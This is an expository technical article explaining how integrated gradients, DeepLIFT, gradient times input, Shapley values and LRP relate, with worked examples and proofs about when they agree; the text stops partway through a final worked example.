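# How integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, gradient times input and Shapley values are related

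## The four methods and what it takes for two of them to agree

Feature attribution divides one output of a model among its inputs. If a neural network grades the severity of an eye disease from a retinal photograph, an attribution is a list of numbers, one for each pixel's contribution to the grade. Doctors can use the list to check whether the grade came from the lesions or from something irrelevant, and engineers can use it to find faults in the network. For example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, noticed that several atoms of one molecule had identical attributions in a chemistry network, although the atoms had different neighbours. They traced this to the network's architecture, which did not fully combine the features of single atoms with those of atom pairs.

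There are many ways to compute such a list, and they often disagree. Four common ones are gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value. Their formulas look quite different, but they give exactly the same numbers on some models and provably different numbers on others.

Let $f$ be the model, restricted to the one output of interest, and let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the input, with one entry per feature. Defining a feature's contribution requires some idea of what the model would have returned without that feature. Most methods use a baseline for this, a reference input $x'$ that represents the absence of signal. The usual baseline is a black picture for images and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text. For networks that take DNA sequences, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017)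 used the background frequency of each of the four letters. The quantity to divide among the features is then $f(x) - f(x')$.

A small example helps to keep the formulas apart. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

with input $(2, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. This is a single unit of a neural network. It forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias, here $-2$) and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The nonlinear function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, so the two features have 3 to share.

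### The formulas

The partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ moves a little and all the others stay put. Standard software computes all $n$ of them in one backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output down to the inputs. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

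Gradient times input is modelled on linear regression, where practitioners have long inspected each coefficient times the value of its input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) applied this product to networks as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In the example, the derivatives at $(2,1)$ are 2 and 1, so the attributions are 4 and 1. Their sum, 5, is more than the actual difference in output between $(2,1)$ and the origin. This is because the estimate extends the slope at the input all the way to the origin, while the function becomes flat before it gets there.

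Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) point out that this formula implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. For any other baseline, the proper counterpart is gradient times difference, which replaces $x_i$ with $x_i - x'_i$.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, replaces the slope at one point by an average of slopes:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

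The path from $x'$ to $x$ is a straight line, so at any point on it every feature has completed the same fraction $\alpha$ of its change. The integral is the average partial derivative along the path, and the factor in front is the feature's total change. In the example, the weighted sum with its bias is $5\alpha - 2$ on this line, which is negative until $\alpha = 0.4$. Both derivatives are zero up to that point, then 2 and 1 for the remaining 60 per cent of the line. The averages are therefore 1.2 and 0.6, and the attributions 2.4 and 0.6. Economists already had this formula as a rule for sharing joint costs. They call it the Aumann-Shapley method, after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. One can derive it from the Shapley value by letting features change in ever smaller steps.

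DeepLIFT also compares $x$ with $x'$, but it does so at every unit inside the network. One runs the network forward twice, on the baseline and on the input, and records what each unit did both times. Each step of the computation then gets a multiplier, the change in its output over the change in its input. For a weighted sum $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ the multiplier from $x_i$ to $z$ is simply the weight $w_i$; the bias drops out because it is the same in both runs. For a nonlinearity $y = \sigma(z)$, the Rescale rule sets

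$$m_{zy} = \frac{y - y'}{z - z'}$$

where $y'$ and $z'$ are the values from the baseline run. If $z$ and $z'$ nearly coincide, the derivative takes the place of the ratio, to avoid dividing by a tiny number. Multipliers chain backward exactly as derivatives do. If $x_i$ reaches a target unit $t$ through intermediate units $h_j$, then

$$m_{x_i t} = \sum_j m_{x_i h_j}\, m_{h_j t}$$

and the attribution to feature $i$ is $(x_i - x'_i)\, m_{x_i t}$. This likeness to the chain rule is what allows one to treat DeepLIFT as backpropagation with a modified gradient. In the example $z$ goes from $-2$ to 3 while the output goes from 0 to 3, so the ratio is $3/5$. Multiplying by the weights and by the changes in the features gives 2.4 and 0.6. The 2017 paper adds a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately; "DeepLIFT" without further qualification will mean the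 Rescale rule.

The Shapley value is the oldest of the four. Shapley devised it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which a group of players earns or owes something jointly and must divide it. To apply it to a model one needs a number $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the features, the worth of having just those features present. The natural choice with a baseline is

$$v(S) = f(x \text{ on } S,\; x' \text{ elsewhere})$$

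Now start from the baseline and switch the features to their input values one at a time, in some order. Note how much the output changes when feature $i$ switches. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of this change over all $n!$ orders. An equivalent formula runs over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

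where $N$ is the set of all features. The two descriptions match by counting. The members of $S$ can come first in $|S|!$ ways, then comes $i$, then the rest in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ ways, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly $S$ precedes $i$. In the example $v$ is 0 for the empty set, 2 for the first feature alone, 0 for the second alone and 3 for both. Switching the first feature first yields changes of 2 and 1. The opposite order yields 3 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The averages are 2.5 and 0.5.

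*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) stresses that this is only one of several Shapley values. Others define $v(S)$ by averaging the model's output over training data, and they can give very different results. The version with a single baseline, which the paper calls Baseline Shapley, is the one that can be compared directly with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, so "discrete Shapley value" will mean this version throughout.

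A fifth method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), also comes up often. Published by Sebastian Bach and colleagues in 2015, it starts with the output $f(x)$ and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it. In the variant epsilon-LRP, each feeding unit receives a fraction of that share equal to its weighted activation (its value times the connecting weight) divided by the sum of all the weighted activations, the bias and a small constant $\epsilon$, which prevents division by a number near zero. On the example, epsilon-LRP gives 4 and 1, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$.

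The five methods have produced three different answers: $(4, 1)$ twice, $(2.4, 0.6)$ twice and $(2.5, 0.5)$ once. The formulas don't make it obvious why integrated gradients, which averages slopes over a whole line, gives the same numbers as DeepLIFT, which takes one ratio. The open questions are whether this match is an accident of the chosen numbers and, if it isn't, how generally it holds.

### Completeness and implementation invariance

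Two properties help explain when two of the methods agree. A method has completeness if its attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. The DeepLIFT papers call this summation-to-delta, and game theorists call it efficiency. A method has implementation invariance if it always gives the same attributions for two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal structures differ.

| Method | Complete? | Implementation invariant? | Cost of one explanation |
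|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | not in general | yes | one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | tens to hundreds of gradients |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | yes, unless units multiply each other | no | two forward passes, one backward |
| Epsilon-LRP | not in general | no | one backward pass |
| Discrete Shapley value | yes | yes | up to $2^n$ model evaluations |

The Shapley value satisfies completeness because the successive changes in any one order add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and so their averages over all orders do too. For integrated gradients, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. By the chain rule, $f$ changes along the straight line at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives both $f(x) - f(x')$ and the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal. The function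 need not be smooth everywhere, so the result also covers networks with ReLU kinks.

DeepLIFT achieves completeness in local steps. At a weighted sum, the weighted changes of the inputs add up to the change of the sum, and at a nonlinearity, multiplying the change in input by the ratio gives the exact change in output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that completeness fails when a network multiplies one unit by another. It also shows that epsilon-LRP is complete with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its nonlinearities return zero at zero. Gradient times input is complete for ReLU networks without biases if the baseline is zero, so a recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), is too strict in listing it as complete only for linear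 functions.

Completeness is one equation in $n$ unknowns, so it guarantees that complete methods agree only when there is a single feature. With two features, for example, the attributions $(2.4, 0.6)$ and $(2.5, 0.5)$ can both be complete.

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value are implementation invariant, because the first two use only derivatives of $f$ and the third uses only values of $f$, none of which depend on how a network computes $f$. DeepLIFT is not, because its multipliers come from the hidden units. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small ReLU networks that compute the same function but receive different DeepLIFT attributions. They attribute the difference to the chain rule, which does not hold in general for ratios of finite changes. It does hold when each unit has a single input, because the intermediate changes cancel, but it can fail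 when a unit has several inputs and the same ratio is used for all of them. The two networks show that Sarpong and Commey are wrong to mark DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as implementation invariant.

LRP also gives the same pair of networks different scores, but only in versions that leave the biases out of the denominator. With the biases included, as in the definition above, the scores are the same up to $\epsilon$. Even this version can give different scores to networks that compute the same function, however. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is identical to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh(x/2)$. If a network applies $\sigma$ directly to its one input, LRP assigns that input a relevance of $\sigma(x)$. If the network instead uses a tanh unit and a bias of $\tfrac12$, LRP assigns the input $\sigma(x) - \tfrac12$, because the remaining $\tfrac12$ goes to the bias.

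Integrated gradients and the Shapley value depend only on the function a network computes, so conditions on the function can be enough to prove that they agree. DeepLIFT also depends on how the network computes that function, so a theorem equating it with integrated gradients needs conditions on the network too. If two networks compute the same function but DeepLIFT gives them different attributions, integrated gradients can match DeepLIFT on at most one of them.

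### Why the cost matters

Integrated gradients has no closed formula for most networks, so in practice one computes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. If the attributions do not add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as completeness requires, the sum needs more points.

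The exact Shapley value takes far more computation than the other three methods, because it requires $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the $n$ features, which means $2^n$ runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, which already takes a little over a million runs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and would need $2^{10{,}000}$ runs, a number with 3,011 digits. Averaging over $M$ random orders of the features, instead of all of them, gives an unbiased estimate whose variance shrinks like $1/M$. But each order takes one model run per feature, so a single order on that image takes about 10,000 runs.

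Proving that a fast method equals a slow one is therefore useful in practice. Where DeepLIFT provably equals integrated gradients, one backward pass gives the same attributions as hundreds. A few hundred gradients can likewise replace a computation too large to finish where integrated gradients provably equals the Shapley value.

### What "agree" can mean

Claims that two of these methods agree come in three strengths. The strongest is that they are equal for every input and every choice of weights within a class of functions or networks. For example, Ancona and colleagues prove that all the gradient-based methods they compare give the same attributions on linear models. A single counterexample shows that a proposed class is too wide.

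Equality in a limit is weaker than exact equality. Sundararajan and Najmi split each feature's change into $m$ pieces and treat every piece as a separate player. They argue that, for smooth $f$, the Shapley value of this larger game approaches integrated gradients as $m$ grows. The ordinary Shapley value is the case $m = 1$, and it can still be far from integrated gradients. For smooth networks, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value also approach gradient times difference, and therefore each other, as the input approaches the baseline, but this shows almost nothing about inputs at a normal distance from the baseline.

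The weakest form of agreement is an approximation found by measurement. Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of input features in tests on several image and text networks, and correlated the resulting change in output with the sum of the removed features' attributions. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients behaved very similarly on this test, except on a recurrent network whose units multiply each other, and they concluded that DeepLIFT is usually a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients. This is useful evidence about the networks they tested, but it does not bound the error on other networks, and two methods can score alike on sums over random sets while differing on individual features.

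Sarpong and Commey credit Ancona and colleagues with a theorem that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients coincide in the limit of small input changes, but the section they cite contains no such theorem. There, Ancona and colleagues state that the chain rule fails in general for average gradients, then refer the reader to their experiments.

Any claim that two methods agree, strong or weak, only makes sense if both use the same baseline. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with the baseline $(1, 0)$, even though the model and the prediction are the same.

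Both methods must also explain the same output. Many classifiers end with a sigmoid, which converts a raw score, the logit, into a probability between 0 and 1. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) consider the probability $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$, which equals 0.5 at their baseline of zeros. At the input $(100, 0)$ the probability is practically 1, and DeepLIFT gives $x_1$ the whole increase of 0.5. At $(100, 100)$ the probability is still practically 1, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ split the same increase and $x_1$ gets only 0.25, although it contributes 100 to the logit both times. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the logit. Someone who computed gradient times input on the logit and DeepLIFT on the probability would get 100 and 0.5 for $x_1$ at the first input, even though both methods give 100 on the logit.

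## Linear and additive models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds a constant:

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b$$

On such a model, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, the Shapley value and gradient times difference all give feature $i$ the attribution

$$w_i (x_i - x'_i)$$

for every input and every baseline.

The partial derivative of a linear model with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ at every point, so gradient times difference gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrated gradients gives the same attribution because it averages this constant derivative along a line. DeepLIFT does too, because its multiplier for a weighted sum is the weight. The Shapley value is the average change in output when feature $i$ switches to its input value, taken over all orders of switching the features. The switch changes only the term $w_i x_i$, so the output changes by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$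 in every order, and the average is the same.

DeepLIFT gives the same result on a stack of several linear layers, because its multipliers follow a chain rule, as derivatives do. But every step inside the network has to be linear, not just the function it computes. For example, subtracting one of the two equivalent ReLU networks of Sundararajan and colleagues from the other gives a larger network that always returns zero. This is a linear function with all its weights at zero, but DeepLIFT gives its features nonzero attributions because the attributions from the two networks do not cancel.

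Gradient times input gives $w_i x_i$, which matches the others only if $w_i x'_i = 0$, meaning the baseline is zero for every feature with a nonzero weight. Epsilon-LRP also gives $w_i x_i$, up to the effect of $\epsilon$, and assigns $b$ to the bias. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, points out that these products sum to the model's score minus the intercept $b$. Since $b = f(0)$, this sum is the change in score from the zero input, but generally not from any other baseline. Gradient times difference, which uses $x_i - x'_i$ in place of $x_i$, gives the correct total for any baseline.

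### An investment example

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the linear case with a model of an investor's total capital after ten years,

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts placed in two investments. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, tell the investor where to put an extra dollar. The second investment returns more than nine times as much per dollar, however much money is already in either.

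If the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, $C$ is 115,000. With a baseline of zero, the first investment contributes $1.05 \times 100{,}000 = 105{,}000$ and the second $10 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}000$. (The paper mistakenly prints 1,000 for the second contribution, but only 10,000 is consistent with its total of 115,000.) The first investment accounts for 91 per cent of the capital despite its much lower return.

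So the two investments rank in opposite orders depending on whether we ask what would change the output or what made up the output. Ancona and colleagues call an answer to the first question a local attribution and an answer to the second a global one. Local attributions are useful for constructing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The terms can be confusing because many writers call any explanation of a single prediction local, as Sarpong and Commey do for all the methods compared here.

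Ancona and colleagues also write that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear. In a linear model, the slope is constant from the baseline to the input, so one can get from the first answer to the second by multiplication. They can't mean that the answers become the same, since the rankings differ in their own linear example.

The example also shows that gradient times input can give the wrong answer when the baseline is not zero. Suppose the investor compares her result with that of someone who put 100,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second. The other person ends up with 105,000, so the difference to explain is 10,000. Gradient times difference correctly gives 0 to the first investment and 10,000 to the second, but gradient times input still gives 105,000 and 10,000.

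For a Shapley value that averages over training data, averaging $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ over the baselines gives $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and the feature's mean. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, state this formula for statistically independent features and credit it to Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who developed SHAP. Independence matters if one fills in the absent features with values that are typical given the present ones. For example, if $f = x_1$ and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, either feature alone determines the output, so these Shapley values split the credit equally, even though $x_2$ has a weight of zero. If one instead draws the absent features from the data independently of the present ones, the formula also holds for dependent features.

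### Sensitivity-n

To compare methods, Ancona and colleagues defined a family of properties called Sensitivity-n. Here $n$ is the size of a set of features, and $d$ will stand for the total number of features. To remove a feature means to set it to zero, which is also the baseline. A method with attributions $a_1, \dots, a_d$ satisfies Sensitivity-n if

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with the features in } S \text{ removed})$$

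for every set $S$ of $n$ features. Sensitivity-$d$ is completeness. Sensitivity-1 requires each attribution to equal the drop in output when one removes that feature alone. A method called occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 automatically, because it computes exactly these drops.

Proposition 4 of the paper states that gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, epsilon-LRP and occlusion satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task in question. It also states that all five methods are then equal. The "if" part holds because, on a linear model with a zero baseline, each method gives $w_i x_i$, and removing a set of features lowers the output by the sum of their terms.

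For the "only if" part, Ancona and colleagues start from Sensitivity-1, which fixes the attribution of each feature. Sensitivity-2 then requires that removing two features together lowers the output by the sum of the two separate drops. They assert that any nonlinear model has a pair of features for which this fails, so that no assignment of one number per feature can satisfy both properties.

The assertion is true of some nonlinear models. With $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1 instead of 2. But the assertion is false for $f = x_1^2 + 3x_2$. At $(2, 1)$, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 4, removing $x_2$ lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 7, so the attributions $(4, 3)$ satisfy Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2. The same reasoning works at every other input.

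A stricter reading of the proposition would require all five methods to satisfy Sensitivity-n at once. Gradient times input gives $(8, 3)$ for this function, which fails Sensitivity-n, so the function would no longer be a counterexample. But $f = |x_1| + 3x_2$ would still be one. The slope of $|x_1|$ is constant on each side of zero, so all five methods give $(|x_1|, 3x_2)$ and satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$, yet the function is not linear if $x_1$ can have either sign.

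What the property really picks out is additive models, in which each feature contributes a term of its own. To see this, suppose a method satisfies Sensitivity-n for every $n$ at every input. Take the equation for removing all $d$ features and subtract the equation for removing all of them except $i$. This leaves

$$a_i = f(\text{only } x_i \text{ present}) - f(0)$$

The right-hand side depends on $x_i$ alone. By completeness, these terms add up to $f(x) - f(0)$, so $f$ is a constant plus a sum of functions of one feature each. Ancona and colleagues make a similar point about a shallow text classifier in their experiments. They say it approximates linear behaviour and explain that each word contributes independently of its context, which describes additivity.

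Proposition 4 shows that the methods agree on linear models, but they can also agree on nonlinear ones, even when they all violate Sensitivity-n. For $f = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(2, -1)$, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP all give $(2, -1)$. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its attribution of 2 violates Sensitivity-1.

### Additive models

An additive model has the form

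$$f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_n(x_n)$$

where each $g_i$ can be any curve. Statisticians call these generalised additive models and value them because one can plot each curve and read off what a feature does. On these models the Shapley value and integrated gradients both give

$$g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$$

though integrated gradients requires that the curves have no jumps.

The proof for the Shapley value is the same as in the linear case. Switching feature $i$ changes only the term $g_i$, so its effect is the same in every order. For integrated gradients, the partial derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $g_i'(x_i)$, which does not depend on the other features. The attribution is therefore an integral in one variable,

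$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i'\big(x'_i + \alpha(x_i - x'_i)\big)\,d\alpha = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$$

by the fundamental theorem of calculus. DeepLIFT gives the same result if the network computes each $g_i$ in a separate branch and no units multiply each other. Each branch then has a single input feature, and completeness leaves only one possible attribution for it. If the network mixes features in its hidden units, there is no such guarantee, even if the function it computes is additive.

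For $x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at $(2, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the formula gives $(4, 3)$. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ rises steadily from 0 to 4, so its average is 2, and multiplying by the feature's change of 2 gives 4. Gradient times input uses the derivative at the input, which is 4, and gives $(8, 3)$. These attributions sum to 11, but the output rises by only 7. Gradient times difference gives the same wrong answer because the baseline is zero.

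Gradient times input can also understate an input's contribution. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog considers $\min(x, 5)$ at $x = 8$. The output is 5 higher than at zero, but the gradient at 8 is zero, so the attribution is zero too. The post reports the same problem in Inception, a large image classifier. For a photograph of a fireboat, the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.999961, but the gradient times input attributions summed to about 0.00005.

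Whether gradient times input fails also depends on how the features are recorded. If $x_1$ is never negative, we can replace it with its square, $u = x_1^2$. The model becomes $u + 3x_2$, which is linear, so gradient times input gives the correct $(4, 3)$. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, note that such a change never affects the Shapley value, which uses only each feature's input and baseline values. The change can affect integrated gradients, since a straight line in the new features corresponds to a curve in the old ones. On an additive model, however, integrated gradients stays the same, because each feature receives $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$ along any path.

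Ward and colleagues prove that any method with six standard properties, including completeness and implementation invariance, must give this attribution for an additive model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that three properties are enough. The method must be complete, it must give zero to any feature that never affects the output, and its attributions for a sum of models must be the sum of its attributions for each model. If a model depends on $x_i$ alone, the second property gives zero to every other feature, so completeness gives the entire change to $x_i$. The third property extends this to sums of such models. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value have all three properties, so they must agree on additive models.

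The condition about jumps matters in practice because many additive models are sums of step functions. The derivative of a step is zero wherever it exists, so integrated gradients assigns zero to a feature even when its crossing a threshold has changed the output. Ward and colleagues use an extension called Generalized Integrated Gradients, which attributes the jump to the feature that crossed the threshold. Shapley values account for jumps without an extension. Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model and estimated its Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, a common approximation. For the feature they plotted, the curve was a step function, and the estimates lay almost exactly on it.

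Few neural networks are exactly linear or additive, so it is useful to know how far the methods can drift apart on a model that is nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a bound for smooth functions whose features all lie between 0 and 1. Let $M$ be the largest curvature of $f$, measured by the norm of its matrix of second derivatives. Any method with the three properties then differs from gradient times difference by at most

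$$\frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

where $d$ is again the number of features and $L$ limits how much the attributions can change when the model's outputs change slightly. They describe the result as closeness to gradient times input, but their formula contains $x - x'$, so that description fits only a zero baseline.

The Shapley value has a finite $L$ because it is computed from outputs. Integrated gradients has no finite $L$, because a ripple that barely changes the outputs can still have very steep slopes. However, the gradient can change by at most $M\sqrt{d}$ between two points of the unit cube, so integrated gradients differs from gradient times difference by at most $M\sqrt{d}$.

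Both bounds can greatly overestimate the difference between integrated gradients and the Shapley value. For $x_1^2 + 3x_2$ the curvature $M$ is 2, yet the two methods agree exactly. Ward and colleagues explain why with the mixed second derivatives $\partial^2 f / \partial x_i \partial x_j$, which measure how the slope in one feature changes with another feature. If these are all zero, a smooth function is additive and every path from the baseline to the input gives the same attributions. For $x_1 x_2$ the mixed derivative is 1, and the attributions depend on the path. If the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ changes one feature at a time, the feature that changes second receives the whole output.

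## A single unit with a nonlinearity

For $\max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(2, 1)$, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both gave $(2.4, 0.6)$, although this function is neither linear nor additive. The two methods agree on any single unit, whatever its weights, bias, input and baseline, as long as the nonlinearity has no jumps. The discrete Shapley value usually differs from both.

### Deriving the equality

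A single unit computes

$$F(x) = A(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $w \cdot x$ is short for $w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n$ and $A$ is the nonlinearity, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. Let $z = w \cdot x + b$ be the weighted sum at the input and $z' = w \cdot x' + b$ the weighted sum at the baseline.

Integrated gradients follows the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. When every feature has completed a fraction $\alpha$ of its change, so has the weighted sum, which then equals $z' + \alpha(z - z')$. By the chain rule, the partial derivative with respect to $x_i$ at this point is $w_i$ times the slope of $A$ there. The weight is constant, so it comes out of the integral, and the attribution to feature $i$ is

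$$w_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 A'\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The integral is now the same for every feature. If $z \neq z'$, substituting $t = z' + \alpha(z - z')$ turns it into

$$\frac{1}{z - z'} \int_{z'}^{z} A'(t)\, dt = \frac{A(z) - A(z')}{z - z'}$$

by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrated gradients therefore gives feature $i$

$$w_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{A(z) - A(z')}{z - z'}$$

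DeepLIFT gives exactly this expression. Its multiplier from $x_i$ to the weighted sum is $w_i$, and its multiplier across the nonlinearity is the ratio. The attribution is the product of these two multipliers and the change in the feature.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove this closed form for integrated gradients as a lemma in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. They assume that $A$ is differentiable and leave out the bias. The result also holds with a bias, which $A$ can absorb by shifting its graph sideways, and with kinks like the ReLU's. It can fail when $A$ has jumps, because integrated gradients gives no credit for them, as on additive models built from steps, while DeepLIFT still divides the full change in output among the inputs.

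Chalasani and colleagues wanted the lemma because it implies that a feature with zero weight gets zero attribution, so a model with few nonzero weights has short explanations. They also trained logistic regressions on two tabular datasets and measured how concentrated the attributions were on a few features. The average concentration was virtually identical for integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT. They say this is because DeepLIFT closely approximates integrated gradients on simple linear models. Their lemma supports the stronger statement that, with a shared baseline, the two methods give each feature the same attribution on a logistic regression.

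If $z = z'$, the ratio is undefined, but the weighted sum stays at $z$ along the whole line, so the slope in the integral is always $A'(z)$ and the attribution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)A'(z)$. DeepLIFT gives the same attribution because it replaces the ratio with the derivative in this case. If $z$ is at a kink, both methods use the slope that the software assigns there, which is normally zero for a ReLU.

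### How the formula divides the change

We can also write the attribution as

$$\big[F(x) - F(x')\big]\, \frac{w_i(x_i - x'_i)}{z - z'}$$

A feature that accounts for a third of the change in the weighted sum gets a third of the change in the output. The ratio in the earlier form is the average slope of $A$ between $z'$ and $z$, which depends only on the two endpoints, not on the shape of $A$ between them.

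The shares add up to one, but they need not lie between zero and one. When features have opposing effects, $z - z'$ can be much smaller than the separate contributions to it. For example, suppose the output is the probability $\sigma(x_1 - x_2)$, the input is $(100, 100)$ and the baseline is all zeros. The weighted sum is 0 at both the input and the baseline, and the slope of the sigmoid at 0 is $\tfrac14$, so integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give $(25, -25)$. These attributions sum to zero, as they should, but a contribution of 25 to a probability is hard to interpret. The Shapley values are $(0.5, -0.5)$. They cannot exceed 1 in size here, because they average actual changes in the probability.

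Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, derive the same equality by expanding a smooth model into powers of the features' changes and working out how each method divides every term. They prove that DeepLIFT, when it passes attributions back through one layer, divides the terms as integrated gradients does, and they call DeepLIFT a "layerwise Integrated Gradients". *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) extends the framework, and its summary table gives one formula for both methods without restricting it to a single layer. The restriction is necessary because the two methods can differ in networks with several layers.

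### Saturation and thresholds

Gradient times input uses the slope of $A$ at $z$ in place of the average slope. The two slopes can differ greatly when the unit is saturated, meaning that further changes in its input no longer change its output.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which equals $\min(x, 1)$. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but gradient times input gives zero, as it did for $\min(x, 5)$, because the function is flat at the input. Along the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages $\tfrac12$ and integrated gradients gives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. For DeepLIFT, the weighted sum $1 - x$ goes from 1 to $-1$ while the ReLU goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio of their changes is $\tfrac12$. The minus signs in front of the ReLU and $x$ cancel, and the attribution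 is again $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$.

The example violates a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Any complete method meets this requirement, because no other feature can account for the change in output.

With two features, saturation also causes occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, to fail. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either feature drops to zero, so occlusion gives both features zero attribution. The gradients are also zero. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value all give $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The Shapley value is nonzero because each feature comes first in one of the two orders, and the first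 feature to switch raises the output by 1.

Gradient times input can also err by giving an input too much credit. A ReLU with one input and a bias of $-10$ returns 0 at $x = 9.9$ and 0.1 at $x = 10.1$. Gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10.1 between these points, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT rise from 0 to 0.1, like the output. Shrikumar and colleagues think this problem affected networks trained to recognise short patterns in simulated DNA. Gradient times input rose suddenly once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern moderately well and barely distinguished between better matches, so some weak matches got too much credit. But on handwritten digits, gradient times input performed about as well as integrated gradients in their tests, which suggests that neither kind of error was common there.

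### A worked example where the Shapley value differs

For $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, moving from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ to the input $(2, 1)$ raises the weighted sum from $-1$ to 2 and the output from 0 to 2.

The unit is active at the input, so both derivatives are 1 and gradient times input gives $(2, 1)$. These attributions sum to 3, which is 1 too high, because the product again does not account for the flat stretch next to the baseline.

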